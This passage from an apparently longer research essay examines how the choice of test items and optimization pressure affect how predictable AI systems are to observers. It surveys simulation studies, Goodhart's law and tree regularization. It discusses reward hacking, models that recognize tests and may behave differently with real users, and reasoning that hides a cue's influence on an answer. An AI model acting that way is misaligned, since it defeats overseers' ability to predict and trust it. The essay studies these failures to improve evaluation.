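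Bills and colleagues could calculate this score on texts that included passages known to activate the neuron strongly, or on random text alone. If a neuron responds to the names of Canadian provinces, and one passage in 2,000 contains such a name, ten random passages have a 99.5% chance of containing none, so they barely test the explanation "names of Canadian provinces". Passages chosen for strong activation reliably test it, but they show little of what the neuron does in ordinary text, where it may respond weakly to many other things. The same explanation can therefore score well on one sample and badly on the other.

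Choosing passages that strongly activate a neuron oversamples a rare region of inputs. This works because a computer can record the neuron's activation on millions of passages and pick out the highest. A tester looking for messages on which a pharmacy assistant will surprise its observer has no comparable number to sort by.

In January 2026, Hong and Roth showed how much the choice of items matters for whole models. They wrote seven follow-ups to each of 50 starter questions that GPT-4 had answered. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each wrote one. The other four came from fixed kinds of edit: overturning an assumption, replacing the key term with a synonym or a broader term, changing a quantifier, and adding a relevant fact.

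Before seeing explanations, the 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answer correctly on 46% to 58% of the follow-ups that models had written, and on 76% of those with a replaced term or an added fact. Accuracy was higher still for changed quantifiers and well below chance for overturned assumptions. With the same starter questions, model and participants, a researcher would have concluded that people predict GPT-4 well or that they do worse than chance, depending on whether the test used only changed quantifiers or only overturned assumptions.

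The effect of explanations on people varied less, from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. With 100 questions of each kind, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Model judges gained more, about 0.31 on average for a weaker judge and 0.15 for a stronger one. The weaker judge gained most consistently on items that replaced terms or overturned assumptions, while items that changed quantifiers were among the best for the stronger judge. So which items best reveal the value of an explanation depends on the simulator.

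In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth chose items in a simpler way. From a collection of reading-comprehension questions, they took one question about a passage as the original and drew another about the same passage at random as the follow-up, which gave 1,204 pairs. The collection includes questions that its writers deliberately made unanswerable, such as when the Office of Eastern Medicine opened, for a passage that mentions only an Office of Western Medicine.

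Across three open models, step-by-step reasoning raised the simulator's rate of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.5 points. Pointing to the most influential sentence in the passage added 10 to 17 points, and pointing to single words added almost nothing.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is surprising, because earlier tests had not found one. In the January study, the two kinds of explanation were about equally useful to model judges, and Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision. Mayne and colleagues even found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations to users were more helpful than their much longer reasoning. These studies used different models and prompts, so the items may not be the only cause of the difference. But the items could contribute, because when both questions concern one passage,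 reasoning about the first is likely to mention facts that bear on the second.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Hong and Roth gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24 points and predictions of the other two models by 18 points on average. So about three quarters of the gain did not depend on which model the reasoning came from. Mayne and colleagues found a similar result when they swapped explanations between models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the normalized gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%.

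In these tests, a simulator thus seems to gain mostly information about the task, which would help it predict any competent model. This information is useful on ordinary items, where competent models tend to agree, but would be less useful for predicting a model on an input where it behaves differently from the others.

### Natural or unusual items

Mayne and colleagues argue that test items should stay close to natural data. They think that editing one feature at a time misses how features combine in a model's reasoning, and that careless editing produces nonsensical items. When they applied an earlier editing method to their datasets, it generated a breast-cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later, and an executive with a very low salary.

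They also object to items that depend on outside knowledge, and borrow an example from Chen and colleagues. A model's output states that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A simulator may understand the explanation perfectly and still fail to predict the model's answer, because the explanation does not include the weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

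This is a good reason to leave the item out of a test that grades explanations, but not out of a test of whether an observer can predict the system. An observer who doesn't know the model's assumptions about dollar bills will mispredict it, and people who rely on his predictions will bear the consequences whether or not the explanation was at fault.

The complaint about nonsense also doesn't apply to all rare inputs. The double-dose question is coherent, and customers do occasionally send such questions. A sample of natural data would probably leave it out because it is rare, but that doesn't make it irrelevant. Even impossible records turn up in practice. If a clerk mistypes a date of birth, a diagnostic tool may well receive a record of a woman in her thirties who had a late menopause, and somebody should know how the tool will respond.

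Mills and colleagues give another reason to use unusual items. Within a familiar distribution, a simulator can often predict well by interpolating between cases it has seen, without understanding how the model works. Close pairs of natural records make this especially easy. In Mayne and colleagues' test, simulators were right on 64% to 75% of pairs before reading any explanation.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Mayne and colleagues accept that their metric describes the average case and may not offer enough assurance where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. They suggest that someone deploying a model in a particular healthcare setting could generate items aimed at the failures that would matter there. They also generated items themselves by having a strong model edit questions about social stereotypes, with instructions to make only edits that described possible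 situations. The normalized gain on 2,013 such pairs was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, against about 35% for both on the main datasets. The subject may explain much of the drop, since the driving dilemmas also touch on social groups and gave similarly low gains. The trial does suggest that generated items can make sense.

Even the "natural" items are partly artificial. The staff-turnover records are synthetic, a program generated the driving dilemmas, and no doctor would describe a patient in the template's words. Models can also recognize items from well-known public datasets. In four of its explanations, Gemini 3 Pro showed signs of recognizing the diabetes questions as coming from a standard research dataset. Mayne and colleagues found only six clear signs of such awareness in more than 145,000 explanations, so it cannot have affected their averages much. But a model that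 recognizes a test may behave differently with a real patient.

Unusual test items do not show how often similar inputs occur in use. The average error on the ALMANACS templates covers topics that Mills and colleagues selected, so it does not estimate how often anyone would mispredict those models in use. In the weighted sum S = Σ w_k s_k, a tester can estimate the accuracy s_k in a rare region by writing items that belong to it, provided they resemble what users send. Only records of real use, such as replayed conversations, can supply the weight w_k.

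Chen and colleagues leave the choice of distribution to the people who build and use a model, who know which inputs they care about. The pharmacy might reasonably want a thousand requests drawn from its log and another 300 written about doses, with a separate score for each set. If it pooled them, dose questions would make up 23% of the test, and the combined score would represent neither its ordinary traffic nor its most dangerous requests.

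## Why an optimized system can become predictable only where it is tested

As long as the pharmacy only reads the scores, a badly chosen set of items can mislead it but cannot change the assistant. Once a developer trains the assistant to score well, or keeps the best-scoring of several versions, the choice of items also influences where the assistant becomes predictable.

### An illustrative model

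The following illustrative model uses invented numbers. Training rewards a system for its task performance plus λ times its simulation score, so λ is the weight given to predictability relative to the task. In each region of inputs, the system can either act as the simulator predicts or take a different action that earns more task reward. Let p be the region's probability under the deployment distribution, q its probability under the test distribution, and Δ the task reward the system loses on each input by acting as predicted. Making a region predictable also carries a fixed penalty c, however often the region comes up. This penalty might represent the training effort needed or the share of the network's capacity that another consistent rule takes up.

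Suppose the observer expects the pharmacy assistant to answer a question about a double dose from the leaflet, but customers give higher ratings when it transfers them to a pharmacist. If the task reward depends on ratings, Δ is the difference in reward between the two responses.

Acting as predicted throughout a region raises the simulation score by q, which is worth λq. It costs pΔ in lost task reward, plus c. Total reward is therefore highest if the system acts as predicted, or "complies", whenever

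λq ≥ pΔ + c

This applies even if the system does not deliberate, because training pushes behavior toward whatever earns more reward. The model assumes that training reaches the behavior with the highest reward, that the simulator's predictions stay fixed, and that they are always right where the system complies and always wrong where it does not. It also assumes that behavior in one region has no effect on behavior in another, which is the most doubtful of these assumptions.

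If the observer expects the action that also earns the most task reward, Δ is zero and the fixed cost is the only obstacle to predictability. Predictability therefore conflicts with performance only where people expect a different action from the one that works best.

### When rarity matters

Suppose the tester samples items from real use, so that q = p, and there is no fixed cost. Then p cancels, and the condition becomes

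λ ≥ Δ

Optimization makes a system predictable in a region of inputs on the same terms whether that region makes up one input in a million or half of them. This is because rare inputs have little effect on both the predictability score and the task reward.

Rarity matters only if something else upsets this balance. If the tester leaves a region out, q is zero and no value of λ is large enough. A finite sample can also miss a region by chance. If complying in a region has a fixed cost c, the condition under q = p becomes p ≥ c / (λ − Δ), provided λ is larger than Δ, so the system complies only in sufficiently common regions.

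Some regions stay unpredictable however common they are, because the unexpected action is so valuable. If λ is 0.1 and Δ is 0.15, the system gains 0.02 and loses 0.03 by becoming predictable in a region that makes up a fifth of use. The tester would notice this region, since the score could not rise above 80%.

Now let λ = 0.1 and c = 0.0001, with three regions:

| Region | p | Δ | Cost of complying, pΔ + c | Gain λq if q = p | Gain λq if q = 1/3 |
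|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.0199 | 0.099 | 0.0333 |
| Unusual | 0.0099 | 0.05 | 0.000595 | 0.00099 | 0.0333 |
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.000105 | 0.00001 | 0.0333 |

When the tester samples from real use, the system complies in the routine and unusual regions but not in the rare one, and its simulation score is 99.99%. Only the fixed cost keeps it from complying in the rare region, where compliance would otherwise gain 0.00001 and lose 0.000005. With the fixed cost, a region with this Δ has to make up at least 0.2% of use before the system complies there.

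Optimizing against a fixed set of 1,000 randomly drawn items creates a further problem. About 90% of such sets contain no rare item. A single rare item would raise q to 0.001 and the gain to 0.0001, still slightly less than the cost, so the set needs at least two, and only about 0.5% of sets have them. Even the unusual region needs six items, and about 7% of sets contain fewer. Drawing fresh items throughout training removes this element of chance, but not the fixed cost.

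If the tester gives each region a third of the items, all three comply. Other weights would achieve this with a smaller λ. Adding up the three conditions gives the smallest λ that can work. The values of q sum to 1, so the left-hand sides add up to λ:

λ ≥ Σ(pΔ + c) = 0.0199 + 0.000595 + 0.000105 = 0.0206

The system complies everywhere at this λ if each region's share of the items equals its share of the total cost. The items would then be 96.6% routine, 2.9% unusual and 0.5% rare, with the rare share 51 times that region's share of real use. For the system to comply everywhere, λ would have to be about 0.06 if the regions had equal shares of the items, and 1.05 if the items were sampled from real use. A λ as large as 1.05 would also force the system to act as predicted where a surprising action would have been much better.

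### Measured and unmeasured tasks

Economists have long studied the same problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on their students' test results. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover. In another example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and the job is worthless without some care. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all his attention to the schedule. On a fixed wage, he is willing to do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as the homeowner asks.

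Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their model also covers a worker who acts differently in different circumstances, with each circumstance weighted by its probability. The illustrative model fits this description, with regions as the circumstances. But in Holmstrom and Milgrom's teaching example, teachers have limited attention, so rewarding one task takes effort away from another. In the illustrative model, rewarding predictability in routine cases doesn't affect the rare region, and a rare region that stays opaque was opaque to begin with. The model therefore shows how optimization could preserve unpredictable behavior, but optimization could create such behavior only if the regions shared a limited resource.

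They also give a formula that covers both possibilities. If the worker is indifferent to risk or the measurement is exact, the best rate of reward for the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is how much effort on the unmeasured task falls when effort on the measured one rises by one unit. If both benefits are 1 and the ratio is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5. For a system trained to be predictable, a positive ratio would mean that training on tested inputs makes its behavior on untested inputs harder to predict, and a negative ratio would mean that it makes that behavior easier to predict. The ratio is zero in the illustration, but only experiments can show its sign in a real system.

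Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot that optimizes a proxy for a person's real goal. The person values several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. They assume resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system reward ad revenue and engagement quality but leave out content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still give up a little of it to get more of an attribute in the proxy.

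They add that this outcome is unsurprising and may not even be bad. It becomes arbitrarily bad if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the others cannot compensate indefinitely. If predictability in an untested region is the omitted attribute, their theorem suggests that the system will sacrifice it entirely, provided it gains something by doing so. In the illustration, it gains the task reward pΔ and avoids the cost c. It would do the same if λ were zero, so the task reward causes the loss of predictability, not the reward for being predictable.

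In a recent preprint, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) make a much stronger claim. They argue that any optimized AI agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluators do not measure, whatever the training method. In their model, the agent gives each quality the weight it has absorbed from its developers' real goals, and evaluation adds weight to the measured ones. Because the agent has a fixed budget of effort, the extra weight draws effort away from unmeasured qualities. The result follows from these assumptions, but they include competition between tasks, which would need to be shown. "Too little" also means less than the developer would ideally want, so the agent could still put more effort into an unmeasured quality than it did before training. Wang and Huang report no experiments, and they concede that the shortfall shrinks when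 effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

### Forms of Goodhart's law

These results are often summed up by the popular version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart originally remarked in 1975, when discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that produce this effect and need different remedies.

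Regressional Goodhart results from noise. If a measure equals the true goal plus random error, whoever picks the highest measurement also tends to pick a favorable error. Suppose a developer has twenty versions of an assistant, each with a true simulation score of 99.41%, and tests each on its own 1,000 random items. The average version will have about six mispredictions, but the best of the twenty will have only about two, so the developer will report roughly 99.8%. A second test on fresh items would correct the figure but would not reveal an opaque region that both samples are likely to miss.

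In extremal Goodhart, selecting strongly for a measure leads to cases unlike those in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds beyond its design limit, so the usual relationship between readings and damage no longer holds in a severe storm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Ordinary assistants that are predictable on routine questions may also be fairly predictable on odd ones, since simple and consistent behavior helps with both. But confirming this on a few dozen ordinary assistants gives little reason to expect it of one that a developer has optimized heavily for its predictability score.

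Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, results on two tests that used to be correlated may diverge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. A model that scores answers learns to score long ones higher because informative answers are often long, and optimizing for its scores then produces answers that are longer but no better. The illustrative model fits this form best, because rewarding compliance in the tested regions raises the score without giving the system the general consistency that would make it predictable elsewhere.

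The illustration does not depend on another agent with its own goals, which the adversarial form requires. Such an agent could be a system that recognizes test items and behaves conventionally only on those, or a company that chooses items on which its product does well.

The harm from optimizing a measure depends partly on how its error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure equal to the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If very large discrepancies are much more common than that, and more common than very large values of the goal, then among the highest scores a higher score can go with a worse result. A simulation score could mislead about safety in the same way if a few mispredictions do nearly all the harm.

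### Whether predictability spreads

The main objection to this illustration is that it treats each region as a separate choice. A neural network uses the same parameters to answer a question about delivery charges and a question about a double dose, so training that changes one answer may change the other. A slight change in the assumptions shows how much the result depends on treating the regions separately.

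A region omitted from the test stays opaque only if the system can treat it differently from the tested regions. Suppose the system cannot distinguish the regions, so it must comply everywhere or nowhere. Complying everywhere gains λ, whatever the test contains, and loses 0.0203 in task reward plus a single fixed penalty, 0.0204 in total. With λ = 0.1, the system therefore complies everywhere, even on inputs that no tester has considered.

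Training won't necessarily teach a system to act on the difference between a dose question and a delivery question, even though most systems can tell them apart. Suppose compliance has spread from the routine region to the rare one. To return to the unexpected action there, the system would have to learn an exception, for a gain of only 0.000005. If learning the exception carried a penalty of 0.0001, as learning to comply did before, the rare region would remain predictable. Rarity thus tends to preserve whatever the system already does in a region. The illustration began with an unpredictable system, so its rare region remained unpredictable.

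Spread can also be partial. Training on the other regions might reduce the penalty for complying in the rare one without removing it. If the tester samples from real use, the fixed penalty in the rare region would have to fall by 95%, from 0.0001 to 0.000005, before the system complied there. If the rare region makes up half the test, the system complies there at the original penalty. Partial spread and heavier sampling of the rare region can therefore work together.

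There is good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. Researchers have found that training a language model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same pattern in models fine-tuned on incorrect answers. One of these models had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before the fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and only in a few narrow areas. Afterward, its misalignment was extensive, and about as bad as in safety-trained models given the same fine-tuning.

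In other results, training carries over less well. *ClawSafety* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use tools, cites a study by Plaut in which safety training survived later training for helpfulness, but the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between agents and chat. It also cites evidence that models trained to reason about safety may refuse too much in chat but obey malicious instructions planted in the material an agent works with. *ClawSafety* also counts emergent misalignment as evidence that safety training does not generalize to agents, which is strange because that result is mainly evidence that the effects of training can spread widely.

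None of these studies trained a model for its simulation score, and a behavior can spread to new inputs without making the model more predictable on them. An observer who knew how a model used to answer medical questions would predict it less accurately after training on insecure code had changed those answers. Likewise, the pharmacy assistant may learn to give short standard replies to delivery questions and then start giving them to questions about double doses. Its behavior would be more uniform, but the observer would mispredict it unless he expected the habit to extend that far.

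### Stratified and stakes-weighted items

A tester who does not want to rely on spread can use stratified testing, which divides the inputs into regions and draws a set number from each, as in the version of the illustration where each region supplied a third of the test. This provides enough rare items to report a separate score for them, and a region's influence on training no longer depends on its frequency.

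Testing every region equally can make the observer's predictions worse, however. If the tester split the inputs into six equally tested regions and 99% of real use still fell in the routine one, the gain from complying there would drop to 0.1/6, or 0.0167, less than the 0.0199 the system loses by complying. The system would stop complying on routine inputs, and the observer would be wrong about 99% of real requests. A developer can avoid this by drawing the same number of items from every region but weighting them differently in the reward.

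A stakes-weighted test weights each item in proportion to the harm a misprediction would do times how often the input occurs. Suppose a misprediction in the rare region causes 10,000 times as much harm as one in either other region. The rare region then gets 50% of the weight, the routine region 49.5% and the unusual region 0.5%. With λ = 0.1, the system complies in the rare and routine regions but no longer in the unusual one, where the gain of 0.000495 is just below the cost. Compared with sampling from real use, the share of requests the observer predicts correctly drops from 99.99% to 99.01%, but the expected harm falls by 99%.

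Stakes alone do not always determine the best weights. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI benchmarks, where a laboratory spends effort on whatever raises its score. They object to the usual practice of averaging all items equally, which treats each as equally valuable. For a benchmark with a single item, their best weight is

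v = w × x / (x + rs)

where w is the item's value to society, x measures how readily effort improves performance on it, s is the noise in the result and r is the laboratory's aversion to risk. With no noise, the weight equals the value. If rs is as large as x, the weight should be half the value. The full version replaces x with a matrix that records which items improve together, so it allows for spread between items. Haupt and colleagues assume that costs rise smoothly from zero, which means that even a tiny weight buys a tiny improvement. With a fixed cost, as in the illustration, a weight below the threshold buys nothing, so a tester might do better to concentrate weight on some rare regions than to give a little to each.

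Somebody also has to decide what the stakes are. Haupt and colleagues used the preferences of 1,500 workers about which tasks AI should take over or assist with, and they acknowledge that this leaves out consumers and safety, among other things. Companies have reasons to influence such decisions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) shows in a formal model that the more depends on a score, the more a firm gains from pushing for test items that suit its product. A firm that can influence which items are included doesn't need to change the stakes weights. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes two errors in a proxy. Misweighting gives the right concerns the wrong relative importance, while a proxy with the wrong scope measures them over only part of the domain. Stakes weighting corrects the first error but not the second, because it cannot add regions missing from the test.

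### Undisclosed items

Testers can also keep their items secret. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares a school test to police patrols. If drivers know which stretches of road the police watch, they slow down there. If they don't know, they have a reason to slow down everywhere, but the chance of a fine on any one stretch may be too small to change how they drive. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated when the desired behavior is hard, and that for students who find learning hard this means announcing exactly what the test requires.

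The illustrative model gives the same result. Suppose a tester with λ = 0.1 reserves 1% of the items for rare topics, of which there are fifty, and complying on a topic brings a total loss of 0.0001. If the tester announces ten topics, each gets 0.1% of the items and a gain of 0.0001, which just offsets the loss, so those ten become predictable. If the tester chooses the topics secretly and at random, each of the fifty has an expected gain of only 0.00002, so none becomes predictable. If the loss per topic were 0.00001, secret selection would make all fifty predictable, while announcing ten would still make only those ten predictable.

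*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimize crime may do best with occasional, random bursts of intense surveillance. Similarly, a tester could announce ten topics now and another ten next year. This would gradually cover all fifty if the system stayed predictable on each topic after testing on it ended, which is more likely when most of the work of complying only has to be done once.

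Drivers and students anticipate tests they haven't seen, but training responds only to the items it uses, so a secret test held back until the end does not make the system predictable in other regions. The developer can, however, anticipate the test and prepare the system for more topics. Alternatively, training can draw new items at every step from a pool too large to memorize, in which case the result depends on which regions the pool contains.

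Keeping test items secret is more clearly useful for making the measurement accurate. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that developers can train systems on data similar to public benchmarks, and that the systems may then learn the style of a good answer without a stable disposition behind it, for example by refusing a harmful request in one wording and complying after a small change. New items that differ only in wording would catch this, but they would reveal little about inputs that neither the old nor the new items cover.

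### Regions nobody has listed

All these methods depend on a person's list of the kinds of input to test. Someone has to define the strata for a stratified test, estimate the harm in each region for stakes weighting, and think of each secret item. If nobody at the pharmacy has thought of customers who take their tablets twice, q is zero for that region under every method, unless a broader category happens to include it.

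A long list of situations to test is hard to write, and λ limits how many regions it can make predictable. At λ = 0.1, the illustration leaves 0.0797 after the lost task reward of 0.0203, which is enough for 797 regions at a fixed 0.0001 each. Even a tester who knew every region and chose the weights perfectly would have to raise λ to make the system predictable in more. The number of situations to cover can also grow faster than anyone can write tests. Wang and Huang count the qualities an evaluator would have to check in an agent that uses tools, including how each pair of tools works together. If every tool and every pair matters, ten tools give 55 things to check and a hundred give 5,050. Testers who could cover 500 could check everything in the first agent but only about a tenth in the second.

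A tester can reserve part of the test for unsorted requests from real use. This sample can include regions that nobody has thought of, but each appears no more often than it does in use, and the illustration's rare region stayed opaque under those conditions. The sample helps more if someone reads the mispredictions and adds new regions to the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend something similar. In their model, a person who regularly revises the proxy after looking at the current state of the world can gain from the robot's work even under adversarial assumptions, provided the person can see which attribute has declined. An opaque region that comes up once in 10,000 requests may go unnoticed for a long time, so automated searches for rare inputs could help.

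Another option is to restrict what the system may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that employers who cannot measure a task often limit the worker's other activities instead of paying for results. Passing dose questions to a pharmacist is a restriction of this kind, but it covers only a risk the pharmacy has foreseen. To cover unforeseen risks, the assistant would have to send the pharmacist every type of request the pharmacy has not tested, so it would need to recognize unfamiliar messages.

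## Experiments that trained models to be easier to predict

Experiments are needed to find out whether predictability spreads from the inputs used in training to other inputs, because the illustrative model cannot show this. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 2017, at first on small networks that made medical predictions and later on large language models. Depending on the study, they trained the system's behavior, the reasoning that an observer reads, or the observer. Only training the behavior is a direct test of the claim that optimization leaves a system unpredictable outside the test.

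### A penalty on long decision paths

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, wanted neural networks whose predictions a person could work out by hand. Their model of something a person can work through was a small decision tree, a series of yes/no questions (is the patient's breathing rate above a certain value?) that ends in a prediction. Their method, tree regularization, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

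training loss = prediction error + λ × average path length

As in the illustrative model, λ sets how much predictability counts relative to the task. To calculate the path length, the method fits a decision tree to the network's outputs, counts the questions each example passes through before reaching an answer, and averages the counts over a set of training examples. Training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the network's weights, which a fitted tree does not provide, so Wu and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from the weights.

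They also considered penalizing the total number of questions in the tree, but preferred the average because a total could penalize an accurate tree that settles most cases quickly, only because a few outliers need many more questions. The method therefore tolerates complexity in unusual cases by design. Suppose 99% of patients reach an answer after four questions and the other 1% need forty. The average path length is 4.36. Cutting the long paths to four questions would lower the average by 0.36, while removing one question from the common path would lower it by 0.99.

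Each final answer in a tree also had to be based on at least five training examples. A situation that occurs fewer than five times in the data therefore cannot have its own rule, however the network handles it.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV, and on speech recordings and synthetic data. At short path lengths, the penalized networks usually predicted outcomes better than standalone decision trees or networks with standard penalties. The fitted trees gave the same answer as the networks on 81% to 93% of test examples. This agreement is the simulation score for an observer who predicts the network by following the tree. It was lowest, at 81%, for predictions of death in hospital. These averages don't show whether the mismatches were spread evenly or fell mostly on unusual patients.

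In a longer paper, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues asked whether a deep network could be human-simulable, "or at least frequently human-simulable". They point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being simple, so a small decision tree fitted to it afterward will misrepresent it. They accept that for some tasks no single small tree closely approximates an accurate network.

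### Penalizing the most complex regions

In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues divided the inputs into regions in advance and allowed a different tree for each. For intensive care, they grouped patients by the severity of their organ failure or by the unit treating them, as the doctors they consulted did.

The obvious penalty, the sum of the average path lengths in all regions, worked badly. The network became too simple in small or simple regions, sometimes giving every patient there the same prediction, while it stayed complex in others. This is probably because the sum counts every region equally, so simplifying a small region lowers the penalty as much as simplifying a large one but causes few extra prediction errors. The network becomes easy to predict in the small region, but only because it has stopped distinguishing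 between the patients there. In the illustrative model, this corresponds to a region with a large share of the test and a small share of real use.

Wu and colleagues then penalized only the region with the longest average path. This left both regions of a test problem with simple but useful rules, though training took about nine times as long. They suspected that each of two regions grew more complex while the other was being penalized. Their final version uses the SparseMax function to penalize the few most complex regions together, which gave nearly the same results at normal speed.

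On an artificial problem with five regions, a network without a penalty classified 83.0% of test points correctly and had an average path of 17.9 questions. A single tree for all regions shortened the path to 6.3 but raised accuracy only to 84.5%. The final regional version reached 93.1% with a path of 8.2.

Across six real datasets, the regional trees agreed with the networks on 89% of test examples on average. Wu and colleagues did not want full agreement, because they thought a network should be free to depart from its tree on difficult examples. That is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, but an observer who uses the tree to predict the network can expect their mistakes to fall on those difficult examples. The regional penalty prevents training from ignoring a small region, provided an expert has listed that region.

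### Counterfactual Simulation Training

People who want to predict what a language model will do usually read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This reasoning can be misleading, since a model may change its answer to match a user's opinion and then justify the new answer without mentioning the user. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning from which a simulator can predict their answers to related questions.

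The method starts with pairs of inputs, which Hase and Potts made in two ways. For the simpler kind, they added a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors one of the answers. The counterfactual is the same question without the cue. For the more general kind, a language model wrote a related question, for instance by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different mixture of substances. They kept a generated question only if the model and the simulator chose different answers as correct. The simulator therefore could not predict the model's answer by solving the question itself and had to use information from the model's reasoning.

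Next, the model answers both questions. The simulator, another language model, reads the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual question. An outcome-only simulator does the same task without seeing the reasoning. Comparing the two simulators' predictions shows whether the reasoning helped the first simulator, misled it or made no difference.

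If the simulator predicts correctly, the reasoning becomes a positive example for training. If not, the reasoning becomes a negative example, and an untrained copy of the model tries up to ten times to rewrite it. For planted cues, the copy is told to state explicitly that the cue influenced the answer. A rewrite counts as a positive example only if it leads the simulator to the right prediction. Rewriting succeeded nearly every time for planted cues, but for at most 70% to 80% of the unfaithful reasoning on generated questions. For the generated questions, Hase and Potts also sampled 16 answers to each original question to have more chances of finding good reasoning.

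Training then minimizes the following loss, leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite:

L = −R log p(good reasoning and answer) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(bad reasoning and answer))

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a text, given the original question. The first term makes the positive example more likely, and the second makes the negative one less likely. R is a weight, set to 5 when the reasoning changed whether the simulator was right. The process runs for up to six rounds, each with new answers and scores.

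Such training can easily alter the behavior it is meant to expose if R is too large. Reasoning can improve on the outcome-only simulator only where that simulator is wrong, which for planted cues is usually where the cue changed the model's answer. A large R therefore rewards the model both for reporting the cue's influence and for being influenced. Hase and Potts found that setting R above 5 could make cues more influential, while setting it to 5 kept their influence roughly constant in large models. To keep the model's answers to the counterfactual questions stable, they also mixed those questions and answers into the training data.

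### Gains on planted cues and general questions

For planted cues, Hase and Potts measured success with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not cue-driven. Plain accuracy would be misleading. The training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, about 35% of the time on MMLU, a set of exam questions. A simulator that always predicted no change would be right about 65% of the time, but its G-mean, the geometric mean of recall and specificity, would be zero.

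Training raised the G-mean on MMLU by about 35 points, which the paper's summary describes as a gain in accuracy. On four other datasets the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. The clearest gain was on SNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where recall rose from 12% to 87% and false alarms stayed below 3%. The outcome-only simulator's results hardly changed on these tests, so the improvement came from the reasoning. In one example, a woman asks whether eating her husband's doughnut was wrong and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model agreed with her, and its reasoning mentioned her opinion but didn't indicate that it had affected the answer. After training, the model still agreed, but its reasoning first reached the opposite verdict and then included a statement that it would adjust its response to her view.

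For general questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on a set of questions about justice. On MMLU, there was no improvement, and both simulators became slightly less accurate. Hase and Potts suggest that reasoning about one question helps more in predicting another when both require the same skill than when each depends on a separate fact.

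On two more datasets, one of everyday moral judgments and one of legal questions, the simulator's accuracy improved for a different reason. The model's answer to one question had become a better predictor of its answer to the next. The outcome-only simulator, which is not given the reasoning, also improved, and Hase and Potts did not train either simulator, so the model's answers must have changed. The loss makes this possible because it rewards the answer together with the reasoning. Because both simulators improved, the simulation score rose without a matching increase in the simulation gain.

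These two datasets come closest to the illustrative model, in which training changes a system's behavior so that an observer can predict it more easily. The test questions were new to the model but of the same kind as the training questions, so they do not show how training affected its answers to other kinds of question.

### Where the gains stopped

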